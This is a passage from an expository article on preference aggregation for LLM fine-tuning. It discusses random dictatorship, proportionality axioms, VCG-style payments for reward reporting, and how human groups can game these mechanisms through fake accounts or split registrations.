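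Random dictatorship largely avoids the problem, because the 40% divide their first choices among the versions and their total stays at 40%. It has a different problem when people are indifferent between answers. If one person doesn't care whether an answer mentions a dose limit and everyone else wants it to, drawing that person and breaking the tie at random may leave out the limit, which benefits nobody. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that, with at least four voters and four options, no extension of the rule to such preferences treats all voters equally and all options equally while remaining efficient and strategyproof.

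A developer can instead sort the answers into types and count each type once, but then someone has to choose the types. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026), which studies how to represent many rankings by a few, uses an axiom that needs no such list. If a group ranks a set of options above all others, the output must reflect this, even if the group's members disagree about which option in the set is best. The 40% would then count as one bloc however many versions there were. But the axiom applies to full rankings, which pooled comparisons don't provide.

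*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) points out that looking only at first choices also misses compromises. In Zhong and colleagues' example, two halves of the population have opposite favourites, and there is one compromise answer. Suppose everyone values the compromise at 0.9. Every comparison is still a tie, so the proportional rule gives each of the three answers a third of the time, for an average reward of 0.63. Random dictatorship never picks the compromise and averages 0.5, while always giving the compromise would average 0.9.

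### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can also discourage misreporting. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as the hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward function and its number of members. The company maximises the members' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer.

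They adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, an auction rule that charges participants for the loss they cause to others. Let W₋ᵢ(θ) be the total reward that model θ gives everyone except group i, minus the penalty. If θ* is the model trained for all groups, group i pays

$$p_i=\max_\theta W_{-i}(\theta)-W_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

Suppose 40 members of group A want caveats and 60 members of group B want plain answers. Each member values their preferred answer at 1, and the penalty is negligible. If both groups report truthfully, the model gives plain answers and nobody pays. If A claims to have 70 members, the model adds caveats to every answer, and A gains 40 but has to pay the 60 that B loses. Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule a group always does best by reporting both its rewards and its size truthfully.

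However, the theorem assumes that each group reports only once. If A registers under two names and claims 70 members under each, the model again adds caveats to every answer. Removing either registration wouldn't change the outcome, since the other would still outweigh B, so neither pays anything. Splitting can also eliminate the charge without false reports. A group with 80 real members would pay 60 if it registered once, but nothing if it registered as four groups of 20.

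Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, an open model, and two simulated groups. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other humorous ones, and in a second task, one wanted faithful summaries and the other high-quality ones. To save computation, the researchers chose among mixtures of models already trained for one preference each. A group could get a better result by inflating its size or distorting its reward function, but after the payments, truthful reporting was best in every case. The full method needs one additional training run for each group. Another version needs less computation because it reuses models saved during the main run, but it loses the strict guarantee.

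The payment rule requires an objective that is a sum over groups, so it doesn't work with the Nash product or the max-min objective. A developer who adopts the rule gives up the inequality aversion that many group-based objectives are meant to provide. The model also treats reward as interchangeable with money, but a patients' charity may care as much as a drug company and be able to pay far less.

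### Truthful feedback without payments

If a developer records who made each comparison, it can identify each person's favourites. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that a single model can then reproduce the average rewards of random dictatorship, exactly or to any desired precision. Truthful reporting is optimal for any weights the developer gives people before seeing their reports. But if every account has the same weight, a person can still gain influence by opening more accounts.

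Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 99 people prefer plain answers by 0.01 each, and one person prefers caveats by 10. Always adding caveats gives a total reward of 10, while random dictatorship adds them 1% of the time and gives about 1.1. The paper proves that this loss can be arbitrarily large, although it was moderate in the paper's four datasets of human choices.

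Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, adjust each worker's weight over time according to how accurate the worker's feedback turns out to be. They prove that this makes truthful feedback the best strategy. The method requires questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road was congested at 5:20 pm, which sensors can later confirm, so it doesn't suit questions such as whether a medical answer should carry caveats. Every worker also starts with the same weight, so unless the platform verifies identities, someone whose weight has fallen can restore it by opening a new account.
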